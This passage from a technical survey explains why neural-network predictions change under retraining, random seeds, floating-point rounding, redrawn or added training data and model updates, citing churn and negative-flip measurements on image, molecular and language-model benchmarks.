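Several of these accounts can be true at once, because most of them explain different parts of the puzzle. Geometry explains how errors can be rare yet close to nearly every input, whatever causes them. A shortage of data and the kinds of solution that training favours are two reasons why the boundary ends up so close to inputs. The squaring network's errors depended on both. It lost its perfect solution because the average loss gave no weight to rare inputs, but the same loss led to a perfect solution when data was plentiful. If training rewards any pattern that predicts labels, we would expect it to pick up non-robust features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another, which would make superposition the mechanism behind it.

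Each of these accounts leaves at least one result unexplained, so they conflict only when somebody offers one as the full explanation. Geometry alone cannot set the distance to the nearest error, because robustness could then improve only if the error rate fell, and Gilmer and colleagues note that training on adversarial examples has improved robustness on MNIST without lowering the error rate. Predictive features don't account for Nakkiran's perturbations, from which a new network learned nothing. A lack of data doesn't explain why the ordinary network still had errors nearby after 50 million points, when the graph method doesn't need that many. The biases of training explain the relabelling result only if the data also contain fragile patterns that real photographs share. Superposition cannot be why Szegedy and colleagues' linear MNIST classifiers misclassify slightly altered digits, because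 these classifiers compute ten scores directly from 784 pixels, with no narrow layer in which features would have to overlap.

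## Why training twice on the same data gives different predictions

A label can also change when the input stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two large convolutional networks (ResNet-152) trained on the same ImageNet photographs from different random initial parameters. Both classified 78.3% of the validation images correctly, but their predictions differed on 10.4% of the images. Because their accuracy is equal, replacing one network with the other corrects as many errors as it introduces, so at most 5.2% of the images are negative flips, which the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong.

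Other measurements are roughly similar in size. The table lists the churn between reruns reported by Bhojanapalli and colleagues and by Summers and Dinneen (*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, 2021). The last column shows churn divided by the error rate of a single model.

| Data | Network | Accuracy | Churn | Churn / error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 99.1% | 0.6% | 0.65 | Summers and Dinneen |
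| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 0.95 | Bhojanapalli and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-14 | 90.0% | 10.7% | 1.07 | Summers and Dinneen |
| SVHN (house numbers) | LeNet5 | 87.2% | 14.3% | 1.11 | Bhojanapalli and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 15.2% | 0.63 | Bhojanapalli and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 1.00 | Bhojanapalli and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 71.9% | 20.7% | 0.74 | Summers and Dinneen |
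| iNaturalist (species) | ResNet-50 | 61.0% | 27.0% | 0.69 | Bhojanapalli and colleagues |

If two models have the same error rate, the share of inputs they disagree on could be as high as twice that rate. In practice, it is roughly 0.6 to 1.1 times the error rate.

Most of the changes happen on inputs the first model got wrong. On ImageNet, a second training run changed 5.9% of the correct answers and 44.8% of the wrong ones. About 4.5% of all images went from right to wrong (negative flips), and because accuracy stayed level, about 4.5% went from wrong to right (positive flips). About 6% went from one wrong label to another.

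### What varies when the data stay the same

A training run starts from random initial parameters and uses the examples in a random order. Most image classifiers also use augmentation, which randomly flips or crops each training image so that the network receives a slightly different version every time. Setting a random seed can make all three repeatable.

Two training runs with the same seed can still differ because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the result of a long sum depends on how the additions are grouped. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor (GPU) computes many parts of a sum at once and may combine them in a different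 order each time. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes a standard test of training speed, lists this among the causes of variation between runs. The property that fails is associativity, the freedom to regroup the numbers, although the paper calls floating-point addition "non-commutative", which would mean that swapping two numbers changes their sum.

In one test by Summers and Dinneen, rounding differences changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003%. Engineers can avoid these differences by fixing the order of operations, but this reduces speed by about 15%.

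Bhojanapalli and colleagues isolated the sources of churn by training a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. On a CPU, churn was 8.0% when everything varied between runs, 7.9% when the runs shared data order and augmentation, and 5.7% when they shared initial parameters. When they shared all three, churn was zero and the final parameters were identical. On a GPU, runs that shared all three still had 3.7% churn, and their parameters diverged within 100 steps.

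### How one changed bit spreads

Summers and Dinneen ran a similar experiment on a larger scale and got a more extreme result. For each source of randomness, they trained 100 ResNet-14 networks on CIFAR-10 and let only that source vary. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images whichever source varied, whether it was GPU rounding or the initial parameters. The disagreement was in the same range when all the sources varied at once, so their effects did not add up.

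To find out how small a difference can change a network's predictions, researchers trained a network twice with every source of variation fixed, except that they changed one first-layer parameter by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one epoch, a full pass through the training data, the two networks' accuracies were 25.74% and 25.56%. After three epochs they were 41.27% and 30.85%, and by the end of training both were near 90%. When the researchers repeated this with other randomly chosen parameters, pairs of finished networks gave different predictions for 10.6% of the test images on average, practically the same as when they trained networks with different random seeds.

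A loss with a single parameter w shows how gradient descent can magnify a difference like that. Take

$$L(w) = \frac{(w^2-1)^2}{4}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(w - w^3)$$

where the second expression is one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. The loss is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1, and there is a hump between them at w = 0. Near the top of the hump $w^3$ is negligible, so each step multiplies w by about 1.1. A run that starts at 0.001 ends at 1, and a run that starts at −0.001 ends at −1. The gap between them grows from 0.002 to 2, although both runs fit perfectly.

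At that rate, a difference of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would grow to 0.5 in about 220 steps. An epoch took about 98 steps in the experiment with the changed bit, so this would take a little over two epochs. The example shows only that a simple loss is enough to produce such growth. A real network has a far more complicated loss, and Summers and Dinneen leave a theory of the growth to future work.

When training steps are small, a gap between two runs grows only where the loss curves downwards, as it does at the top of a hump. The cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier never curves downwards. Accordingly, when Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in linear classifiers, no test predictions changed, but the instability returned with one hidden layer.

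The two sets of experiments conflict on whether the amount of churn depends on the source of randomness. In the ResNet-32 runs, sharing the initial parameters lowered churn by more than a quarter, and rounding alone caused less than half of the full amount. The length of training may explain part of the conflict. In *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan (2023) multiplied a single parameter by 1.001 at the start of training on CIFAR-10. In short runs, the altered network disagreed with the unaltered one on 7.0% to 7.5% of the test images, compared with about 8.5% for two different seeds. After 128 epochs, the figures were 5.14% for the altered network and 5.19% for different seeds, so a small initial difference seems to take time to reach its full effect.

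Training runs can diverge even if they are identical at first. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then introduced randomness. The accuracy of the finished networks varied almost as much as when the randomness was present from the start.

### Are the changed labels near-ties?

If two runs produced almost the same probabilities, the predicted label would change only for near-ties, such as 0.48 for "dog" and 0.44 for "wolf", and only because the classifier has to choose one label.

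Bhojanapalli and colleagues checked whether the probabilities themselves change between runs. For each image, they divided each model's probabilities by its largest one, summed the absolute differences between the two models over all classes, and halved the total. On ImageNet the average was 35%, more than twice the churn. The runs therefore differ substantially in their probabilities, not just in which of two nearly tied classes ranks first. But the average includes the many images whose label stayed the same, so it can't be used to tell how close to a tie the models were on the images whose label changed.

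Making a network more confident does little by itself to reduce churn. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards concentrated probabilities, churn on ImageNet fell only from 15.2% to 14.9%. A wider gap between a model's two largest probabilities keeps its label from changing after retraining only if the probabilities from the two training runs do not also move further apart.

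### Equally good models that disagree about individuals

Real problems have many solutions that are almost equally good, unlike the toy loss, which had two perfect ones. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the term "predictive multiplicity" for problems in which models of almost equal accuracy make conflicting predictions.

The smallest example has 100 people and two yes-or-no features, with 25 people for each combination of answers. The true label is positive if exactly one answer is yes. No straight line separates the two classes, so the best linear classifiers get one of the four groups wrong and have 75% accuracy. There are four such classifiers, each wrong about a different group. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and each person gets the wrong label from one classifier and the right label from the other three.

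Marx and colleagues define two measures for this. Let $h_0$ be the most accurate model and S the set of models whose error rate is higher by at most ε. Then

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

Discrepancy is the largest churn that switching to a single rival model can cause. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one rival model, which can be a different model for each person. In the example, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%.

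They applied the measures to COMPAS, a dataset about people arrested in the United States, with 5,380 records and 18 features. The task was to predict whether a person would be arrested again, and the best linear classifier was wrong for about a third of the people. To calculate ambiguity, they searched, for each person, for the most accurate linear classifier that gave that person the opposite label from the best classifier. They counted the person if this classifier's error rate was within one percentage point of the best classifier's. Ambiguity was 44%, and discrepancy was 17%.

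Those figures come from a search for models with conflicting predictions, so they are not comparable with the churn between two ordinary runs. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 linear classifiers with different penalties on large weights, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy 7%. Repeated training would miss the conflicts that the search found, because the usual loss of a linear classifier has a single minimum and retraining with a new seed would return practically the same model every time. Zero churn between runs therefore does not imply that the data determine each person's label.

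### Equal on the test set, different elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that are equally accurate on data like the training data. These models may differ in accuracy on other kinds of input. The procedure does not determine which of them it returns, or how that model behaves on such input.

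Fifty ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, differing only in their random seed, had a mean accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary validation images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The same networks were then tested on artificially damaged copies of those images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
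|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Increased brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The result for pixelated images is the most convincing because it uses the same photographs as the first row. Networks trained with different seeds had nearly the same accuracy on the originals, but their accuracies varied more than 20 times as much on the pixelated copies. A network's accuracy on ordinary images also poorly predicted its rank on the pixelated ones.

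Churn rose as well, from 16.0% on ImageNet to 50.9% on ObjectNet, but it was about two thirds of the error rate on both datasets. The comparison is also uneven because ObjectNet shares only some of ImageNet's classes, and churn on ImageNet images from those classes was already 24.5%. The variation in accuracy is therefore better evidence of underspecification than the rise in churn is.

Starting from a shared pretrained network reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, 30 times from the same starting point. Accuracy on ImageNet was 86.2%. Churn was 6.4% on ImageNet and 25.3% on ObjectNet. They also tested ten versions of a model for diagnosing eye disease from photographs of the retina, which differed only in the random start of fine-tuning. The versions varied more in quality on images from a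 type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

### The case that the variation is harmless

Jordan argues that people worry too much about differences between runs. His evidence comes from about 350,000 trained networks, most of them small ResNets on CIFAR-10. Across 60,000 runs of 64 epochs each, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run was 1.4 points ahead of the worst.

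He tested whether choosing the best runs would help by splitting the test set into two halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Those runs had happened to do well on the particular images in the first half and were hardly better at classifying new ones.

A simple model shows how runs with nearly the same accuracy can disagree on many images. Suppose that every run classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 1,000 right. Average accuracy is 95%. The number of correct images varies with a standard deviation of √250, or about 16, so test accuracy varies by about 0.16 points even though no run is better than another. If there are two possible labels, two runs disagree on about half of the 1,000 images, which gives churn of 5%. Jordan measured close to the same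 variation in accuracy and the same churn.

Real images are not all certain or all coin flips, so Jordan estimated for each image i the share $p_i$ of runs that classify it correctly. If the images vary independently, the variance of test accuracy on n images is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,(1-p_i)$$

For long runs, the formula closely matches the measured variance. In one example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes are independent, 21.97% of the runs should get both right, and 21.84% did. Any variance beyond what the formula predicts indicates real differences in quality between runs, and this excess, after a slight rescaling, was used to estimate those differences. The standard deviation of accuracy on unlimited new data was an estimated 0.033 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.034 for ImageNet.

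This is strong evidence about average accuracy on the original kind of data, but not on other kinds. On ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces the photographs with drawings, Jordan's estimate rises to 0.257 points. He presents this as a caveat to his claim, and it fits the findings of D'Amour and colleagues. Some models also vary in quality on familiar data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model, 1,000 times each to decide whether one sentence paraphrases another. The estimated standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, so some seeds did produce better versions of the larger model. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and the result does not establish how the variation changes with size.

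### Why reruns have to differ

Jordan's second claim, that the variation is inevitable, rests partly on the sensitivity to tiny changes and partly on an argument about calibration. A collection of runs is calibrated if the share of runs that choose a label equals the probability that the label is right. In a calibrated collection, for example, 70% of the images that 70% of the runs label "dog" show dogs. Earlier work had found that collections of independently trained networks are roughly calibrated.

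If all runs gave identical answers, 100% of them would agree on every image, so calibration would require every answer to be right. Calibrated runs must therefore disagree on some images unless their error rate is zero.

With two classes, the amount follows from a short calculation. Take the inputs for which a share p of the runs chooses the first class. By calibration, a share p of these inputs really belongs to it. A run errs if it chooses the first class and the truth is the second, or the reverse, which has the probability

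$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

Two runs disagree if one chooses the first class and the other chooses the second, which also has probability 2p(1−p). Churn should therefore equal the error rate. If the inputs also vary independently, the variance of test accuracy is the error rate divided by 2n. Jordan tested this formula on the 126 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, and it predicted the measured variances almost perfectly.

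By the same reasoning, churn also equals the error rate for calibrated runs with more classes, which explains why the two were similar in the measurements above. The ratio of churn to error rate was between 0.95 and 1.07 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet the ratios were 0.63 and 0.74, so those runs agreed more often than calibrated runs would, and their agreement rate was an overestimate of their accuracy.

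This argument proves that nobody can remove the variation between runs and keep the networks calibrated. "Inevitable" is still too strong, because calibration is an observation about current networks. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixed every source of randomness and trained ResNet-32 on a CPU, the runs had no churn, but they still got 8% of the images wrong.

### One person, one decision

A stable average is little help to someone whose own result depends on the seed. If the images in the coin-flip model were 10,000 loan applicants, every run would be equally accurate, but the seed would determine the result for 1,000 of them. A lender that deploys a single run gives each of those applicants one answer, and neither the lender nor the applicant sees the answers from the other runs.

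Marx and colleagues made this objection before Jordan wrote. They argue that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result. They want developers to report ambiguity the same way as test error. Where good models conflict, a developer could give the person the more favourable prediction or not deploy a model at all.

Conflicting predictions may also affect some groups more than others. Models with nearly equal performance disagreed about 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians when predicting arrests for violent crime. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which studies models that output a risk instead of a label, found ambiguity of 39% for African Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics when predicting arrests. The most affected group therefore depends on the task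 and on what counts as a conflict, but an average over everyone would hide the differences in both cases.

Jordan's results are consistent with this, because he measures a model's quality over a whole distribution. They also strengthen the objection: if no run is better than another on the doubtful cases, the lender can't use accuracy to justify preferring the answer a particular applicant received. Fixing the seed would make that answer repeatable, but another seed could still have reversed it.

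## How adding, removing or redrawing training data changes predictions

Training data usually change from one run to the next. A customer asks a company to delete her records, a laboratory adds last month's measurements, or an online shop adds a product category. Each of these changes can alter the predicted labels of unrelated inputs. In the comparisons below, only the training sets differ, and the test inputs stay the same. Models are trained from scratch unless stated otherwise. Training sets described as alike are statistically alike because they come from the same source.

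### Removing or adding one example

Suppose a classifier takes one number as input and puts its decision boundary halfway between the averages of its two classes. The training examples are 1, 2 and 3 for class A, and 7, 8 and 12 for class B. The averages are 2 and 9, so the boundary is at 5.5, and a test input of 5.2 gets the label A. If the 12 is removed from the training data, the average of class B falls to 7.5, the boundary moves to 4.75, and 5.2 gets the label B.

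When the examples are people, removing one person's record from the training data can change the label the model gives someone else. Black and Fredrikson (2021) called this leave-one-out unfairness. According to *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022), they formalised how stable a model is when a single training point is included or left out.

The effect of a training example on a neural network's predictions is hard to measure because retraining changes some predicted labels even when the data stays the same. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the usual definition of an example's influence ignores this by assuming deterministic training. Fixing the seed may not help, because Summers and Dinneen found that changing the last bit of one parameter produced as much churn as changing the seed, and deleting an example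 disturbs training far more than that. A label may therefore change after a deletion even if the deleted example had no particular bearing on it.

A fair test of how one training example affects a prediction compares many training runs with the example and many without it. Suppose a loan application is approved in 50% of runs with a certain record and 52% of runs without it. With m runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/m). Reducing it to one percentage point takes 5,000 runs on each side, and the two-point difference would still be only just detectable. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. Testing every example multiplies the number of runs by the size of the training set, so at 5,000 runs per example, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would require about 250 million runs.

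Adding an example can also change a prediction. Putting the 12 back into the toy problem returns 5.2 to class A, and anyone free to choose the added value could put the boundary wherever they liked. Data poisoning attacks use this effect. The attacker adds examples to the training set so that the trained classifier mislabels a chosen test input, which doesn't need to be altered. One example has much less influence in a large training set than in a set of three, so the number an attacker needs depends on the data, the model and the training method.

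### Redrawing the whole training set

A laboratory that had happened to test different molecules would have trained a different classifier. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how different. Their cross-sample churn at a test input x is the probability that two classifiers disagree about it when each learns from its own sample of N examples:

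$$\rho(x) = P_{S_A,\,S_B}\,[\,h_{S_A}(x) \neq h_{S_B}(x)\,]$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are independent samples from the same population. A laboratory has only one sample, so Prastalo and Jablonka used the bootstrap, which makes each new training set by drawing N examples at random from the original N, putting each one back before drawing the next. From the molecules a, b, c, d and e, it might draw a, a, c, d and d. A given molecule is never drawn with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, or about 37% for large N, so each new set contains about 63% of the original molecules, some of them several times. Two such sets have about 40% of the original molecules in common.

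For each dataset, they set aside a fixed group of test molecules and trained ten networks, each on its own bootstrap sample of the rest. They averaged the churn over all 45 pairs of networks. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 units. For most datasets, the input was a list of 2,048 zeros and ones showing which small structures occur in the molecule.

They started with 17 datasets and kept nine for the main comparison. The main requirement was that the networks be at least five percentage points more accurate than always choosing the most common class. By the paper's figures, the margin was 11.9 points on one of the excluded datasets, so its exclusion looks like a mistake. The last column of the table shows the churn divided by the average error rate, as for the reruns on identical data.

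| Dataset and subject | Training examples | Accuracy | Accuracy difference within a pair | Churn | Churn / error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI, liver damage | 304 | 72.4% | 4.1 points | 16.8% | 0.61 |
| CYP2D6-Sub, breakdown by an enzyme | 427 | 75.2% | 4.2 points | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| Pgp, blocking a transport protein | 780 | 84.2% | 2.0 points | 10.3% | 0.65 |
| BACE, blocking an enzyme | 968 | 77.9% | 1.8 points | 16.1% | 0.73 |
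| TADF, light-emitting molecules | 1,007 | 80.6% | 1.3 points | 12.7% | 0.65 |
| MOF-thermal, heat stability of porous materials | 1,251 | 71.8% | 1.5 points | 21.8% | 0.77 |
| BBB-Martins, passage into the brain | 1,300 | 86.7% | 1.7 points | 8.0% | 0.60 |
| BBBP, passage into the brain | 1,305 | 83.8% | 1.5 points | 8.5% | 0.52 |
| AMES, genetic mutations | 4,658 | 77.9% | 1.6 points | 15.2% | 0.69 |

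Comparing accuracies misses most of the disagreement because changes in opposite directions cancel. On the 242 test molecules in BACE, a typical pair of networks disagrees about 39, but one network classifies only about 4 more molecules correctly than the other. Since there are two classes, exactly one network is right about each of the 39, so the better network gets roughly 22 of them right and the other gets roughly 17.

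This much churn is not unusual for such error rates. Churn here is 0.5 to 0.8 times the error rate, compared with roughly 0.6 to 1.1 times when image classifiers were retrained on identical data.

### Is the data sample or the seed responsible?

Each of the ten networks also had its own random initial parameters, so the measured churn includes some effect of the seed. To help separate this from the effect of the data sample, Prastalo and Jablonka replaced each network with the average of five networks trained on the same bootstrap sample from different initial parameters. Averaging cancels much of the seed's effect but keeps the sample's. On eight of the nine datasets, churn changed by at most 1.1 percentage points with each of the three training/test splits they tried. On MOF-thermal, it fell by about 4 points. For most of these small datasets, the data sample seems to matter much more than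 the seed.

Churn persisted with more training data and did not fall steadily. On subsets of BACE, it was 18.2% with 200 training molecules, 15.3% with 500, 14.9% with 800 and 16.1% with all 968. The rise at the end depends on which molecules are in the pool. Churn also depends on the kind of network. One that takes a molecule's atoms and bonds as its input had 23.0% churn on BACE, with slightly lower accuracy.

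Churn also differed between classes, which the average over all molecules doesn't show. In BBB-Martins, churn was 5.2% for the class containing 78% of the test molecules and 18.0% for the remaining 22%. In CYP2D6-Sub, it was 8.2% for the more common class and 25.1% for the rarer one.

### What the bootstrap can and cannot estimate

The bootstrap affects the churn estimate in two opposing ways. Each network trains on only about 63% of the available molecules, which should make it less stable than a network trained on N different molecules. But any two networks share many molecules, which should make them agree more than networks trained on independent samples from a large population, which would share hardly any. For a simple quantity such as an average, the two effects cancel almost exactly. Nobody has shown that this holds for the labels of a neural network. Prastalo and Jablonka state that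 all their figures refer to the bootstrap version of churn.

Redrawing the training data also changes it more than most updates do. A laboratory that adds 50 molecules to 968 keeps all the old ones, whereas a bootstrap sample leaves out more than a third of the original 968. The 16.1% for BACE therefore measures how much the labels depend on which molecules the laboratory happened to have, and it probably overstates the data's effect in a small update.

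The estimates also depend on the test molecules. Churn was 12.5%, 16.1% and 18.1% on three splits of BACE. Because all the samples come from one source, the method doesn't show what happens when a laboratory moves on to a new kind of molecule.

### Consequences for a shortlist

Chemists often use such classifiers to choose which molecules to make and test next. Prastalo and Jablonka compared each network's ten highest-ranked test molecules. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared molecules divided by the number of distinct molecules across both. The average overlap ranged from 0.56 for DILI (about seven shared molecules) to 0.03 for AMES (less than one).

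A shortlist can change without getting worse. On AMES, 89% of the molecules on the shortlists belonged to the predicted class, compared with 51% of all the test molecules. There were hundreds of suitable molecules, and each network ranked different ones at the top. This may not matter to a chemist who needs ten good candidates, but it matters a great deal if another group has to reproduce the choice or if the aim is to find the single best molecule.

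### Predicting which labels will change

A user might want to know in advance which labels are fragile. The cheapest indicator is the entropy of the network's probabilities,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

which is highest when all classes are equally probable. With two classes, it is 0.69 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.20 for 0.95 and 0.05. If labels changed only in near-ties, entropy would find them.

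But many of the networks' probabilities were far apart. Prastalo and Jablonka measured the gap between two networks' probabilities p and q by

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_c (p_c - q_c)\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

If one network gives a class a probability of 0.55 and the other gives it 0.45, the gap is 0.02. If they give it 0.95 and 0.30, the gap is 1.23. The average gap over all test molecules was between 0.38 and 1.12, depending on the dataset. These averages are too large to come from near-ties alone.

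An extra training run probably works better than entropy because a single network's output doesn't directly show how its prediction would change with other data. A network may give a molecule a probability of 0.95 because a few similar molecules happened to be in its training sample. The low entropy makes the label look safe, but a network trained without those molecules may choose the other class. Training a second network on another bootstrap sample directly tests whether the label changes with the data.

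In the comparison, which the paper describes as needing one extra run, a user checks the 10% of test molecules that look most fragile. Choosing them by disagreement between networks found 25% to 60% of all label changes, depending on the dataset, and choosing them by entropy found 21% to 47%. Disagreement beat entropy by about 13 percentage points at most, and by less than one on DILI.

One extra run still misses many fragile labels. If half of all possible networks give a molecule one label and half give it the other, a second network agrees with the first half of the time, and the molecule looks stable. When users check 30% of the molecules, one extra run finds 48% to 83% of the changes, while scores from all ten networks find 58% to 100%. (The introduction of the paper credits the higher figures to a single extra run, but its later analysis shows that they need all ten.)

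### More examples of the same classes

When a dataset grows, the new model usually becomes more accurate but still loses some correct answers. Yan and colleagues trained one ImageNet classifier on half the images of each class and another on all of them. The error rate fell from 28.6% to 23.7%, but the new model misclassified 3.98% of the test images that the old one had got right. This rate, like the others for images below, is a share of all test images. (The relative rate printed beside it would correspond to only 3.3%, so one of the two must be a slip.)

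Even the higher figure is no larger than the share of images that go from right to wrong when a model is retrained on unchanged data. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that this happened to about 4.5% of ImageNet images between two runs with similar accuracy. The comparison is rough because the training methods differed, but it suggests that most of the negative flips after the data doubled came from retraining itself, not from anything misleading in the new images.

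### More classes

Adding classes does more damage. In another experiment by Yan and colleagues, the old model knew 500 ImageNet classes and the new one knew all 1,000. They tested both on images of the original 500, and the negative flip rate was 8.05%, about twice the rate for added examples. (A caption gives the network as ResNet-18, but the text and the number of parameters point to the larger ResNet-50.)

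Ricci and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*. The old model was trained on half the classes of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and the new one on all of them. The table shows results for images of the old classes, without any measures to prevent negative flips. The share of corrected errors follows from the other figures.

| Data and update | Error of old model | Error of new model | Negative flips | Corrected errors |
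|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 both times | 33.3% | 40.4% | 14.0% | 6.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 both times | 25.6% | 28.4% | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 25.6% | 22.3% | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer with only the last layer trained | 13.3% | 19.4% | 7.1% | 0.9% |

A larger new network was more accurate than the old one on the old ImageNet classes, despite the added classes, but predictions for 6.1% of the images still changed from right to wrong.

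The last row is the best evidence that the new classes themselves cause negative flips. The transformer was already pretrained on ImageNet, and the researchers trained only its final layer, which amounts to a linear classifier on fixed features. Retraining a linear classifier on the same classes should change very few labels, so nearly all of the 7.1% must come from the added classes. The scarcity of corrections is consistent with this, since each new class is another wrong label that an old image could receive.

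### Why new classes shrink old margins

The simplest reason is that a new class competes with the old ones for the highest score. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 5.0 for "cat" and 3.2 for "deer", the next-highest class, so the margin is 1.8. If the new model also has a class "dog" and gives it 4.6, the margin falls to 0.4, even though the scores for "cat" and "deer" haven't changed. If "dog" gets 5.3, the margin is −0.3 and the label is wrong. When the old scores stay the same, adding a class can reduce a margin or leave it unchanged, but can't increase it.

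Ricci and colleagues add a geometric reason. A network's last layer assigns a direction to each class, and an input scores highly for a class if its features point that way. Training tends to spread the directions out so that the smallest margin is as large as possible. Suppose the features consist of only two numbers. The directions then lie on a circle, and five evenly spaced classes are 72 degrees apart. With ten classes, the angle is 36 degrees. If all lengths are 1, an input that points exactly towards its own class has a margin of

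$$1 - \cos\frac{360^\circ}{K}$$

for K classes, or 0.69 for five and 0.19 for ten. Ricci and colleagues trained a network with two features on CIFAR-10 to make the crowding visible. After the new classes joined, some images of old classes crossed into neighbouring sectors.

In a wider layer, the geometric effect can be tiny. If the number of features is at least K − 1, the directions can all be equally far apart, and the margin in the same calculation becomes K/(K − 1). Going from 50 to 100 classes lowers it only from 1.020 to 1.010. A ResNet-18 normally has 512 features, more than enough for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, so this crowding can explain little of the 14% of negative flips there. It is more relevant to the ImageNet experiments, where the networks had only 128 features for 1,000 classes.

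The third reason is that some new classes resemble old ones. Adding dogs to the two-feature network interfered with what it learned about cats. A feature such as fur may separate cats from aeroplanes and ships, but it does little to separate them from dogs. The new network has to rely on finer differences, so some cats that were easy to classify become harder to classify. Ricci and colleagues propose margin-preserving training, which counteracts these effects by favouring the old classes.

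### New versions of language models

Updates to language models change many things at once. Sheng and Lu compared six pairs of old and new open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They treated one pair, Llama 2 and Llama 3, as a special case because the new model was so much stronger. The other five were ordinary updates, such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. The models always chose the most probable next word or word fragment, so their answers did not vary randomly.

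The table covers the five ordinary updates. Flip rates are shares of the questions that the old model answered correctly. The last column shows how well the old model's low confidence predicts which of those questions the new model will get wrong. It gives the probability that the old model was less confident on a randomly chosen question that the new model gets wrong than on one it still gets right, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

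| Benchmark | Task | Correct answers lost | Predictive value of low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice, many subjects | 25% to 29% | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| GPQA | Multiple choice, hard science | 29% to 47% | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3% to 24% | 0.54 to 0.68 |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 5% to 55% | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 10% to 25% | 0.44 to 0.64 |
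| MBPP | Programming | 10% to 14% | 0.48 to 0.70 |

A model update can introduce new errors even when it greatly improves accuracy. Llama 3.1 scored 23.6 percentage points higher than Llama 3 on MATH but got a fifth of the questions Llama 3 had answered correctly wrong. Mistral's update gained only 1.8 points on MATH and lost more than half of the earlier version's correct answers.

The multiple-choice figures need care because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Qwen2.5 answered 147 of the 448 GPQA questions correctly, or 33%, compared with 25% expected from guessing among four options. If it knew the answers to about 10% of the questions and guessed the rest, two thirds of its correct answers would be luck. A successor with the same knowledge that guessed independently would lose about half of the 147. Qwen3 lost 41.5% of them, which is weak evidence that it had lost any knowledge.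 The MMLU-Pro rates are also smaller as shares of all questions, at 7% to 12%.

Low confidence in the old model predicted lost answers fairly well for multiple-choice questions but poorly for programs. Difficulty therefore explains some of the lost answers, but not all. For the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, the relationship reversed on MMLU-Pro, with a value of 0.30, so the old model had tended to be more confident about the answers that were lost. Yan and colleagues similarly found that, in image classification, images with negative flips had relatively high uncertainty but were not clearly separate from the others.

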